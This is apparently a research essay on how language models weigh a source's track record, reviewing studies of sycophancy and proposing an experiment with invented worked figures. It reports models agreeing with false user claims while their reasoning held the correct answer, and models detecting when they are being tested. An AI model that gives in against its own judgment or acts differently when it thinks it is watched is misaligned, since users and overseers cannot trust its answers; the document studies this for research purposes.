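Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news outlet had given a particular figure, and asked again. They used 132 real outlets with published reliability scores. The correlation between an outlet's reliability and how much the models revised their answers was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with popularity was 0.07. When two outlets made equally inaccurate claims about the same question, the models revised more for the more reliable outlet only 51–52% of the time.

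Some of this indifference is reasonable, because an outlet's general reliability is weak evidence of whether it would correctly report the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. But it is hard to see why popularity should count for more than reliability.

The models could partly judge the outlets' reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each source before revising, their ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41, and their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46. Rating the sources first also raised the correlation between revisions and the published scores to 0.09. Zhou and colleagues' models similarly made better use of a record after writing down which peer had been reliable. In both cases, the models seem to have needed the source's reliability written out before they would use it.

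Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at using the reliability of its source. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, so later models may differ.

### Training a model to apply a threshold

Training can teach a model to distinguish between sources if the training examples require it. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) first tried a common approach with Qwen2.5 7B, rewarding it for resisting social pressure and for updating on testimony, regardless of whether the source was reliable. As they put more emphasis on updating, the rate at which the model followed a reliable source rose from 0% to 97%, but the rate at which it rejected a source no better than chance fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model followed the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the chance-level source 52% of the time,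 so this training only shifted the model between trusting sources too little and trusting them too much.

They then built training examples around the rule derived earlier for questions with two answers. Under this rule, a model that is 70% sure of its answer should switch if a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, but a model that is 80% sure should not. Preference training on these examples raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 84%. The surer the model was of its own answer, the more reliable a source had to be to change it, although the model was somewhat too reluctant to switch. Supervised training on the same correct replies failed, with only 50% of decisions correct.

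This is good evidence that the trade-off between sycophancy and useful updating is not inevitable. But the trained model was easy to fool. When Yang and Yeung gave it an independent audit of a source's accuracy and then had the source claim a different figure, it followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. It had learned to apply the threshold to whatever figure the source gave for itself, so a dishonest source could pass by claiming to be right 95% of the time.

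### Whether a shared history makes models more agreeable

A model can learn a lot about a user from a long conversation history, but usually very little about how often they are right. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 college students use a chatbot for two weeks in one continuous conversation, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's history in the context. The conflicts came from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

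Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. The student's full conversation added 12 percentage points, and a short memory profile distilled from it added 45. For Claude Sonnet 4, the conversation added 2 points and the profile 33. Neither made a significant difference to GPT-5.1.

If trust had been building up over the two weeks, the full conversation should have had at least as much effect as a profile summarizing it. In these two models it had far less. However, the prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalize the reply, which may explain much of the difference.

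Jain and colleagues also replaced the students' conversations with unrelated artificial ones of the same length. These added 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout, where the real conversations had added 25. So most of the real conversations' effect in these two models didn't require knowledge of the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude many of them.

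The test also measured whether models would criticize someone, not whether they would believe a factual claim. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with flattering or excessively validating the user, so the test's results may be weak evidence of whether a history makes a model believe more of what a user says.

### Repeating a claim

A user who repeats a claim doesn't build up a record of accuracy. Suppose a user is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their opinion should multiply the odds on their answer by 1.5, whether they give it once or 25 times. A model that counted 25 repetitions as independent opinions would multiply the odds by about 25,000. If the model has good reason to think the claim is false, it should also lower its estimate of the user's reliability.

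Unlike repetition, a good new argument can justify a change of mind whoever makes it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a user who defended either a false factual assumption or a stereotype and had to give a new argument every turn, for up to 25 turns. The test therefore can't isolate the effect of repetition. The table shows how often the four commercial models had asserted the user's false belief as true by the fifth and the last turn. The percentages for factual assumptions include a few cases (2–8%) in which the model never gave the correct position in the first place.

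| Model | Factual, turn 5 | Factual, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These rates are high for current models, but they don't show that the models trusted the user more over time. In conversations about facts, when Claude Sonnet 5 had held out for five turns, it gave in within the next five 34% of the time, but when it had held out for 20 turns, it gave in during the last five only 7% of the time. Growing trust should have made it more likely to give in. However, the conversations in which it held out longest were probably about the facts it was surest of, so its resistance could have weakened within a single conversation without showing up in these averages.

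Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their position, which is another bad sign, because a user's feelings are not evidence for a factual claim. In one conversation about how traffic lights work, DeepSeek's reasoning identified agreement with the user as a lie, but its reply agreed anyway. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analyzed turns where the model gave in. Those replies look more like compliance than a change of belief.

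### Stated scores and observed records

Experiments that state a source's reliability can show whether a model gives the source the right amount of influence for its accuracy. The model has no past answers to count or grade, so mistakes in doing so can't explain a failure like that of the two small models. The prompts also contain no earlier rounds of agreement, so a model that follows a source described as 90% accurate more than one described as 20% accurate can't be continuing a pattern of agreeing.

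A stated score such as "correct 95% of the time" doesn't show the model how much evidence the estimate is based on. One mistake should halve the source's influence if the estimate is based on twenty right answers, but should change almost nothing if it is based on thousands.

Models don't treat the amount of evidence consistently, even when the prompt states it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open-weight models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a sentence giving the number of heads and tails. They then showed sixteen new tosses and used the change in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence counted as. It should have been 64 in both cases. The list counted as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary counted as 9 to 151.

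The bias varied with the model and the question, so an experimenter could not apply a constant correction. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3 32B gave the summary about five times the weight of the list, while Qwen3.5 397B gave the summary less than half the weight of the list. When Li and colleagues asked about the next toss instead, both models gave the summary and the list roughly equal weight.

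Reasoning helped a great deal. With it, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarized. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also came close to 64 for both the list and the summary, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55 to 73% of the weight of the list. A source's record of answers is probably harder to use than these lists, because nobody has to judge whether a coin toss was correct.

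Even a small change in the wording of a score can matter. Yang and Yeung trained their model on reliability scores written as decimals. The model still made the right decision 81% of the time when they wrote the scores as percentages, but only 43% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when they wrote that a source had been correct "on about 3 of 4 comparable cases".

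## How to test for over-trust

No published experiment appears to combine an observed record, a change of speaker and a Bayesian standard on questions with known answers. An experiment that did could distinguish between the three views. The design below is a proposal, and all the results in its worked examples are invented.

### A single trial

In each trial, the model under test first sees an unfamiliar agent, Agent B, answer one four-choice question in each of eight rounds. On a final question, an agent endorses one of the options and the model gives its own answer. Every trial starts a new conversation, so the model can't learn from one trial to the next.

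| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Agent B's record | 8 right out of 8; 4 out of 8; 0 out of 8; no record |
| Who endorses the final answer | Agent B; Agent C, which has no record |
| Past answers | Marked right or wrong; unmarked |
| Subject of the final question | Same as the record; different |
| Cost of a wrong final answer | 10 points; 1,000 points |
| Earlier replies | The model's own; another model's; a fixed "Noted" |

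A record of four right answers out of eight is a useful comparison with no record at all. Under the uniform prior, Agent B's expected reliability is 50% in both cases, so its endorsement should have the same effect. If the endorsement has more effect after the mixed record, the mere presence of past answers is probably the cause.

In the no-record version, Agent B still posts eight messages, but they are neutral passages with the same length and layout as the answers. Li and colleagues used a short description of a town library this way in their coin-toss experiments. The filler makes Agent B just as familiar without showing how accurate it is. It also guards against the effect Jain and colleagues found, where even unrelated conversation made some models more agreeable.

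Marking the past answers right or wrong may matter a great deal, judging by a similar experiment on people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each discussion, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

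Participants relied heavily on the adviser from the start and cut back when it proved wrong, rather than gaining trust when it proved right. Comparing only the best and worst records would not have shown this, so the experiment needs the version with no record.

The subjects of the record and the final question should vary independently. If every record were in geography and every mismatched question in medicine, a difference between matched and mismatched questions might arise only because the medical questions were harder. Half the records should therefore be in geography and half in medicine, with final questions from both subjects after each type of record.

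The model's earlier replies are hard to control because they will differ between versions if the model writes them live. One solution is to have the model answer the eight earlier questions alone, save its answers, and show them before Agent B's in every version, so that the same replies fit any record.

Each trial allows one final message and one reply, and all trials are scored the same way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates involve rates that aren't comparable. Unequal numbers of attempts would cause the same problem here.

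The endorsed option should be right in half of the trials. If it were always wrong, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### Changing the speaker

The most important control is to have Agent C, instead of Agent B, make the final claim in the same words. Agent B's record is still in the context, but it contains no information about Agent C. If the record makes the model follow Agent C too, trust in Agent B can't be the whole explanation.

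The key quantity is the effect of a good record when Agent B speaks, minus its effect when Agent C speaks:

key quantity = (good record, B speaks − no record, B speaks) − (good record, C speaks − no record, C speaks)

Each term is a log-odds shift, measured from the model's answer after the same eight messages with no endorsement. This baseline is needed because the earlier rounds could change the answer for reasons other than trust, for instance by serving as solved examples.

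The Bayesian multiplier is 27 for a source that is right eight times out of eight and 3 for a stranger. The record should therefore make Agent B's endorsement nine times as strong, a difference of 2.20 in log-odds. It should add nothing to Agent C's endorsement, so the key quantity should be 2.20.

That figure depends on the two agents being unrelated, so the prompt should state this. If a model assigned a 50% probability to the agents having the same accuracy, it would be right to trust Agent C more after Agent B did well. Agent C's multiplier would then be 7, and the key quantity should be only 1.35.

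*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between web pages, uses a strict swap of this kind. It pairs items that meet a request equally well and removes the sources' names from their titles and excerpts. It then shows each pair with the real web addresses and with the addresses exchanged, in both orders. Because the items stay the same, a consistent change in preference must come from the address.

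The key quantity can mislead if an experimenter reports it alone. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* calculated a similar difference of differences to test whether crediting a river spirit gave a good forecaster more authority on spiritual matters. For GPT-5 it was +15.3 points, even though the record's effect on spiritual claims fell slightly when the forecaster credited the spirit, from 4.3 to 3.4 points. The difference was positive only because the effect on natural claims fell much further, from 11.5 to −4.7. Experimenters should therefore report all four shifts.

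### Calculating over-trust

For any one condition, over-trust is the observed shift minus the Bayesian one:

over-trust = observed log-odds shift − Bayesian log-odds shift

A negative result means that the model trusted the source too little. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a 20% chance before anyone endorses it, and then responds like this:

| Who endorses it | Probability afterwards | Observed shift | Bayesian shift | Over-trust |
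|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, no record | 50% | 1.39 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Agent B, after 8 right out of 8 | 95% | 4.33 | 3.30 | 1.03 |
| Agent C, after Agent B's 8 out of 8 | 70% | 2.23 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

The model over-trusts Agent B by 1.03, and without Agent C an experimenter would probably conclude that the model had given the good record too much weight. But the record also added 0.85 to Agent C's influence, although it was no evidence about Agent C. Subtracting this from the 2.94 it added to Agent B's influence leaves about 2.10, slightly below the correct 2.20. This model therefore gave Agent B's record about the right weight, but mistakenly became more agreeable towards everyone.

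If Agent C's endorsement had raised the probability only to 50%, the key quantity would have been 2.94, and the model would have over-trusted Agent B specifically because of Agent B's record.

These figures assume a uniform prior, and a different prior can change the conclusion. With a prior of ten imaginary right answers and ten imaginary wrong ones, the correct key quantity is 0.59 instead of 2.20. An experimenter can largely avoid disputes about the prior by making the uniform prior true, which requires drawing each agent's accuracy uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, generating its answers at that accuracy, and telling the model how this works.

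In such a population, an agent with eight right answers out of eight will be right on the next question 90% of the time. The experimenter can still select equal numbers of right and wrong final claims, because each prompt contains only one trial and so can't reveal the selection. Any overall accuracy figure should then weight right claims nine times as heavily as wrong ones.

### What each view predicts

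The table compares the three views with a model that follows the Bayesian standard. The numbers are log-odds after eight right answers out of eight.

| Result | Bayesian model | Too much trust | Poor use of records | Pattern continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key quantity | 2.20 | Well above 2.20 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Effect of the record when Agent C speaks | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | As large as for Agent B |
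| Key quantity with past answers unmarked | About 2.0 | Still too large | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Key quantity with a different subject | About 0.85 | Barely lower than before | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Agent B endorses an answer after 0 right out of 8 | Belief falls | Belief falls | Belief rises about as much as after 8 out of 8 | Depends on the earlier replies |
| "Noted" replaces the earlier replies | No change | No change | No change | The record's effect shrinks for both agents |

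The figure for a different subject assumes a 50% chance that the agent's skill carries over. The figure for unmarked answers assumes that the model is 70% sure of its own answer to each earlier question and that its mistakes are independent of the agent's.

A real model may well fit more than one column. For example, a key quantity of 1.0 and a rise of 0.5 in Agent C's influence would mean that the model used the record too little and also became more agreeable in general.

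Even when the speaker changes, if the earlier replies always match Agent B's answers, a model could learn "the assistant repeats what Agent B says" and ignore Agent C without judging anyone's accuracy. The "Noted" version removes that pattern. In a tougher test, the earlier replies would disagree with Agent B in rounds where Agent B was marked right. Trust based on accuracy would push the model toward Agent B's answer, while a habit of disagreeing would push it away. The marks would also show that the assistant had been wrong eight times, which is a good reason for it to doubt its own answer, so this version needs its own no-endorsement baseline.

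Another control is a record that nobody could grade. Agent B might state the codes of eight invented items, with no marks to show which codes were right. These answers give no evidence of accuracy, so Agent B should have no more influence than a stranger. If its influence rises anyway, the model is responding to familiarity or to a run of confident statements.

### Two methods from research on sycophancy

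The Bayesian shift of 3.30 shows how much the model should move, but not where it goes wrong if it moves too far. It may have misread the record, or read it correctly and then given it too much weight. A method from Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, can help to separate these errors. They asked models for their own probabilities and used Bayes' rule to calculate what each model should have concluded from them:

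P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × (1 − P(X))]

X is the claim and E is the evidence, which here would be Agent B's endorsement. The experimenter would ask the model how likely Agent B was to endorse this option if the option was right, and how likely if it was wrong.

Suppose the model answers 95% and 2%. Those figures imply that the endorsement should multiply the odds by 47.5, a log-odds shift of 3.86. If the model's actual shift is 4.33, its over-trust of 1.03 has two parts. Overrating Agent B accounts for 0.57, and going further than its own estimate justified accounts for 0.47. The model's own figures aren't enough as a standard, because a model that rated Agent B infallible could be consistent with that rating and still be badly wrong.

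Atwell and colleagues also compared three conditions: no opinion, an opinion from a named third party, and the same opinion from the user. The third-party condition isolates the user's extra influence, much as Agent C isolates Agent B's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the user's opinion moved the log-odds by 0.15, of which 0.07 was specific to the user. For Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of the 1.16 shift was specific to the user.

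Sycophancy sometimes brought models closer to the Bayesian answer. When a model had underreacted to the evidence, the user's opinion could push it in the right direction by accident. The same could happen with track records, so a model can reach the right final probability without using the record well.

Multiple-choice answers also miss a lot of deference, because a model can lean towards a claim without endorsing it. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this in ordinary replies. They wrote prompts about 349 propositions, with users ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two language models then judged how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the proposition. For each proposition, they fitted a line:

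log-odds of the reply's support = a + b × log-odds of the user's support

The Pander Score is the average slope b, multiplied by 100. If a model scored 20, a user who moved from 50% to 90% confidence would move the model's expressed support from 50% to about 61%. In ordinary conversation, scores for leading models ranged from about 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19.

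To adapt this to track records, the experimenter could have Agent B express different degrees of confidence, from "possibly" to "certainly", and compare the slopes with a good record and with no record. Some final messages should ask for a piece of work that assumes the claim, since models deferred more in that setting.

The slope in this experiment should be above zero, because an endorsement from a source with a good record is new evidence. Botas and colleagues screened out prompts that supplied new evidence, so they counted any remaining movement as deference. They warn that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs can score well on their test. Such a model would score even better here if the experimenter assumed that less movement was always better.

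### Paying to check

Paid checks like those in Chen's game would show whether the model in this experiment acts on its trust when mistakes are costly.

Suppose the final question is about an invented item with four equally likely codes. If Agent B names a code after getting eight out of eight answers right, that code has a 90% chance of being right. If the penalty for an error is 10 points, accepting the code has an expected loss of 1 point, so the model should check the correct answer if it has to give up less than 1 point to do so. With no record, the chance is 50%, and checking is worth up to 5 points. If the penalty is 1,000 points, the limits rise to 100 points with the record and 500 without it.

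The experimenter can vary how many points the model must give up to check, and find where it stops checking. A model that won't give up more than half a point after Agent B's perfect record is acting as if the chance of an error were 5% rather than 10%. In log-odds, it over-trusts Agent B by 0.75.

The model should pay more to check the source when the penalty for an error is larger. If it doesn't, even though its estimate of the source's reliability is about right, the problem is in how it handles the stakes.

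Some models check every teammate too much or too little, and Agent C also helps distinguish this habit from trust in a particular teammate. Chen argues that a model that was only saving money would check everyone less, whereas one that trusted a teammate would check only that teammate less. After a perfect record, a model with good judgment would still pay up to 5 points to check Agent C but no more than 1 to check Agent B.

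### Requests the model should decline

Testing compliance with dangerous requests would be risky, and the results would depend heavily on each developer's safety training. A harmless substitute request avoids both problems. For example, the application could tell the model to give out an invented library's shelf numbers for open books but not for reserved ones. A user makes eight requests about open books and then asks for a reserved one. If the model complies, it breaks an instruction without harming anyone.

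Eight proper requests should not make the model any more likely to break the instruction, because the instruction makes no exception for users who have behaved well. In the swapped-source version, the application announces just before the final request that a different user has taken over.

The final request should be for an open book in half of the trials, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would look very safe. If a good record raised compliance with forbidden requests from 20% to 30% and cut refusals of legitimate ones from 15% to 5%, it would have made the model more willing to help in general, which does some good as well as some harm. If only compliance with forbidden requests changed, there would be no such benefit.

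Other versions could use eight correct factual answers instead of eight proper requests. Accuracy is even less relevant to whether someone may have a reserved book, so any effect would show that trusting what a source says also makes the model more willing to obey it.

A rule about library books is an imperfect stand-in for a model's refusal to help with weapons, mainly because the rule comes from the prompt and the refusal comes mostly from training. A model could break the library rule but still refuse to help with weapons, or possibly the reverse. A test with the library rule can show that a track record affects compliance, but not how large the effect would be for a dangerous request.

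### How many trials

Suppose a good record raises the rate at which a model adopts a wrong answer, or grants a forbidden request, from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the experiment needs about 290 trials:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The key quantity compares four cells instead of two, so it has more random error. Detecting a difference of the same size takes roughly twice as many trials per cell, or about 580.

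Running all 192 combinations of the six factors would take about 111,000 trials for each model. A smaller plan starts with the four records and two speakers, using marked answers, one subject, low stakes and the model's own replies. Those eight combinations need 4,640 trials. Each further version needs only the good record and no record, each with both speakers, which takes 2,320 trials. Testing all five versions brings the total to about 16,000.

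These totals assume independent trials. If an experimenter built 580 trials from only 20 sets of earlier rounds, trials that shared a set would tend to produce similar results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on a test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Making up for that would take about nine times as much data.

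Using the same final questions in every condition helps a lot, because researchers can then compare results question by question. In Miller's example, where two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance of the difference by a third. A benefit is likely here because Guo and colleagues found that the questions on which a friend's hint moved a model most were largely the same ones on which a dog's hint did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

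Measuring log-odds takes many replies to each question, since a single answer says little about a probability. Guo and colleagues collected 200 to 500 replies per question in each main condition and calculated:

log-odds = log((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

k is the number of replies that choose the endorsed option, out of n. The halves keep the result finite when every reply is the same, but they also limit how large it can be. With ten replies, the highest possible value is 3.04, so if a model started at 50%, even a correct shift of 3.30 would be too large to measure. With 200 replies, the highest possible value is 5.99.

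The final questions should leave room for the endorsement to raise the probability of the endorsed option, which should be perhaps 10% to 50% before the endorsement is added. After choosing the questions, the experimenter should measure these starting probabilities again with fresh replies. Some options will have measured 20% only by chance, and their return to their usual probability would otherwise look like an effect of the endorsement.

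Asking 100 questions 200 times each in eight endorsement cells and four baselines produces 240,000 replies. This would be enough to detect an excess of about 0.4 if the key quantity varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1.5. Generating that many replies is affordable with a small model but expensive with a leading one that reasons at length, which is why Guo and colleagues used only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

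Asking the model for a probability takes less compute. Atwell and colleagues did this and also asked how many times out of ten the model would give a certain answer. The second question produced less consistent beliefs on average. Stated probabilities would need to be checked against repeated answers on a smaller set of questions, particularly because the models in KAIROS changed their answers without much change in confidence.

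### What could go wrong

**The model may recognize a test.** *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also distinguished the two internally.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In one earlier study, altering this awareness changed safety-relevant behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on answers.

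If every condition looks equally artificial, much of the effect of that artificiality should cancel out in the key quantity. But one condition could look more like a test than another. For example, a source that is right eight times and then makes an obvious mistake looks suspicious. To check for this, the experimenter can show the finished transcripts to separate copies of the model, ask how likely each transcript is to be a test, and compare the answers across conditions.

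Replies borrowed from another model could change how test-like a transcript seems. In *EvalDetectBench*, which model had written a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Replacing the last few messages with new ones from the judging model did not remove the effect. The comparison between the model's own replies and another model's therefore has the greatest need of a check for this difference.

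**The model may already know the answer.** An experimenter can't easily tell from a single reply whether a model knew the answer or guessed it. Invented facts solve this problem because no training data could contain them. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 with made-up items, such as one whose assigned code was AMBER.

Invented facts can't show whether a good track record overrides the model's own knowledge, because the model has no knowledge of them. The experiment also needs questions about real facts. Comparing results on the two sets would show whether the model gives its own knowledge enough weight.

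**Small changes in wording may matter more than the record.** Atwell and colleagues tried three phrasings of the same opinion on Llama 3.2 3B. The total shift was 0.48 with "I think", 0.55 with "I believe" and 1.11 with "I'm pretty sure". The last phrase expresses more confidence, but a difference that large could easily hide the effect of a record.

The result also depends on how the experimenter asks for the answer. In Li and colleagues' coin-toss study, the stated estimates of three small models barely followed a list of 64 tosses, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.32, where 1 would mean following it fully. But the slope was 0.74 when one of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted the next toss instead. An experimenter who asked only for stated estimates might have concluded that the record had no effect on the model.

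Each condition should therefore use the same several wordings and at least two ways of reading the answer. Li and colleagues also measured how much their results varied when only the wording changed. An effect of the record that is no larger than this variation should be treated as weak evidence.

**The model may not accept the stated set-up.** The Bayesian calculation assumes that the model treats the prompt's description as true, including that the marks are correct, the agents are unrelated and their accuracies are random. The models that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards predictors that the prompt described as never right, so they may have ignored the description or treated it as false. Apparent over-trust in a source could therefore partly result from the model not relying on the prompt's description.

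Separate copies of the model should answer a few questions about the set-up, such as how often Agent B was right and whether B's record is evidence about Agent C. The copy that answers the final question shouldn't answer these first. Models in earlier experiments made better use of a source's reliability after writing it down, so answering these questions could change the result.
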